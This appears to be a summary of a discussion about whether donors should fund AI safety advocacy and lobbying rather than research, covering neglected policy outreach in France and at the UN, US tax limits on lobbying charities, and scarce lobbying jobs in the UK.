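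Advocacy still seems neglected where the work is slow and personal. In response to the point about election money, the author argues that the groups spending it target voters and rarely reach the 100 to 1,000 people whose decisions matter most. He guesses that about five people in all of France meet with policymakers and journalists to discuss AI risks, and he knows of fewer than five core AI safety organisations that regularly engage with the United Nations. He is less sure about the United States.

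American charities that offer a tax deduction can do only limited lobbying, so donors who want to fund a group that can lobby freely have to give up the deduction. In an example from *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a deductible gift of $1 million costs someone with an income of $5 million about $659,000 after federal tax. At the same cost, that donor could give only about $659,000 to the lobbying group, which would have to do at least 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Dickens replied that advocacy charities such as PauseAI are short of money too, though he wasn't sure that would still be true a year later.

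Money isn't reaching some of the people who could do this work. One commenter on that post, who had five or six years of lobbying experience and contacts in the relevant British government departments, had found only one or two suitable openings in AI safety in the previous six to twelve months.
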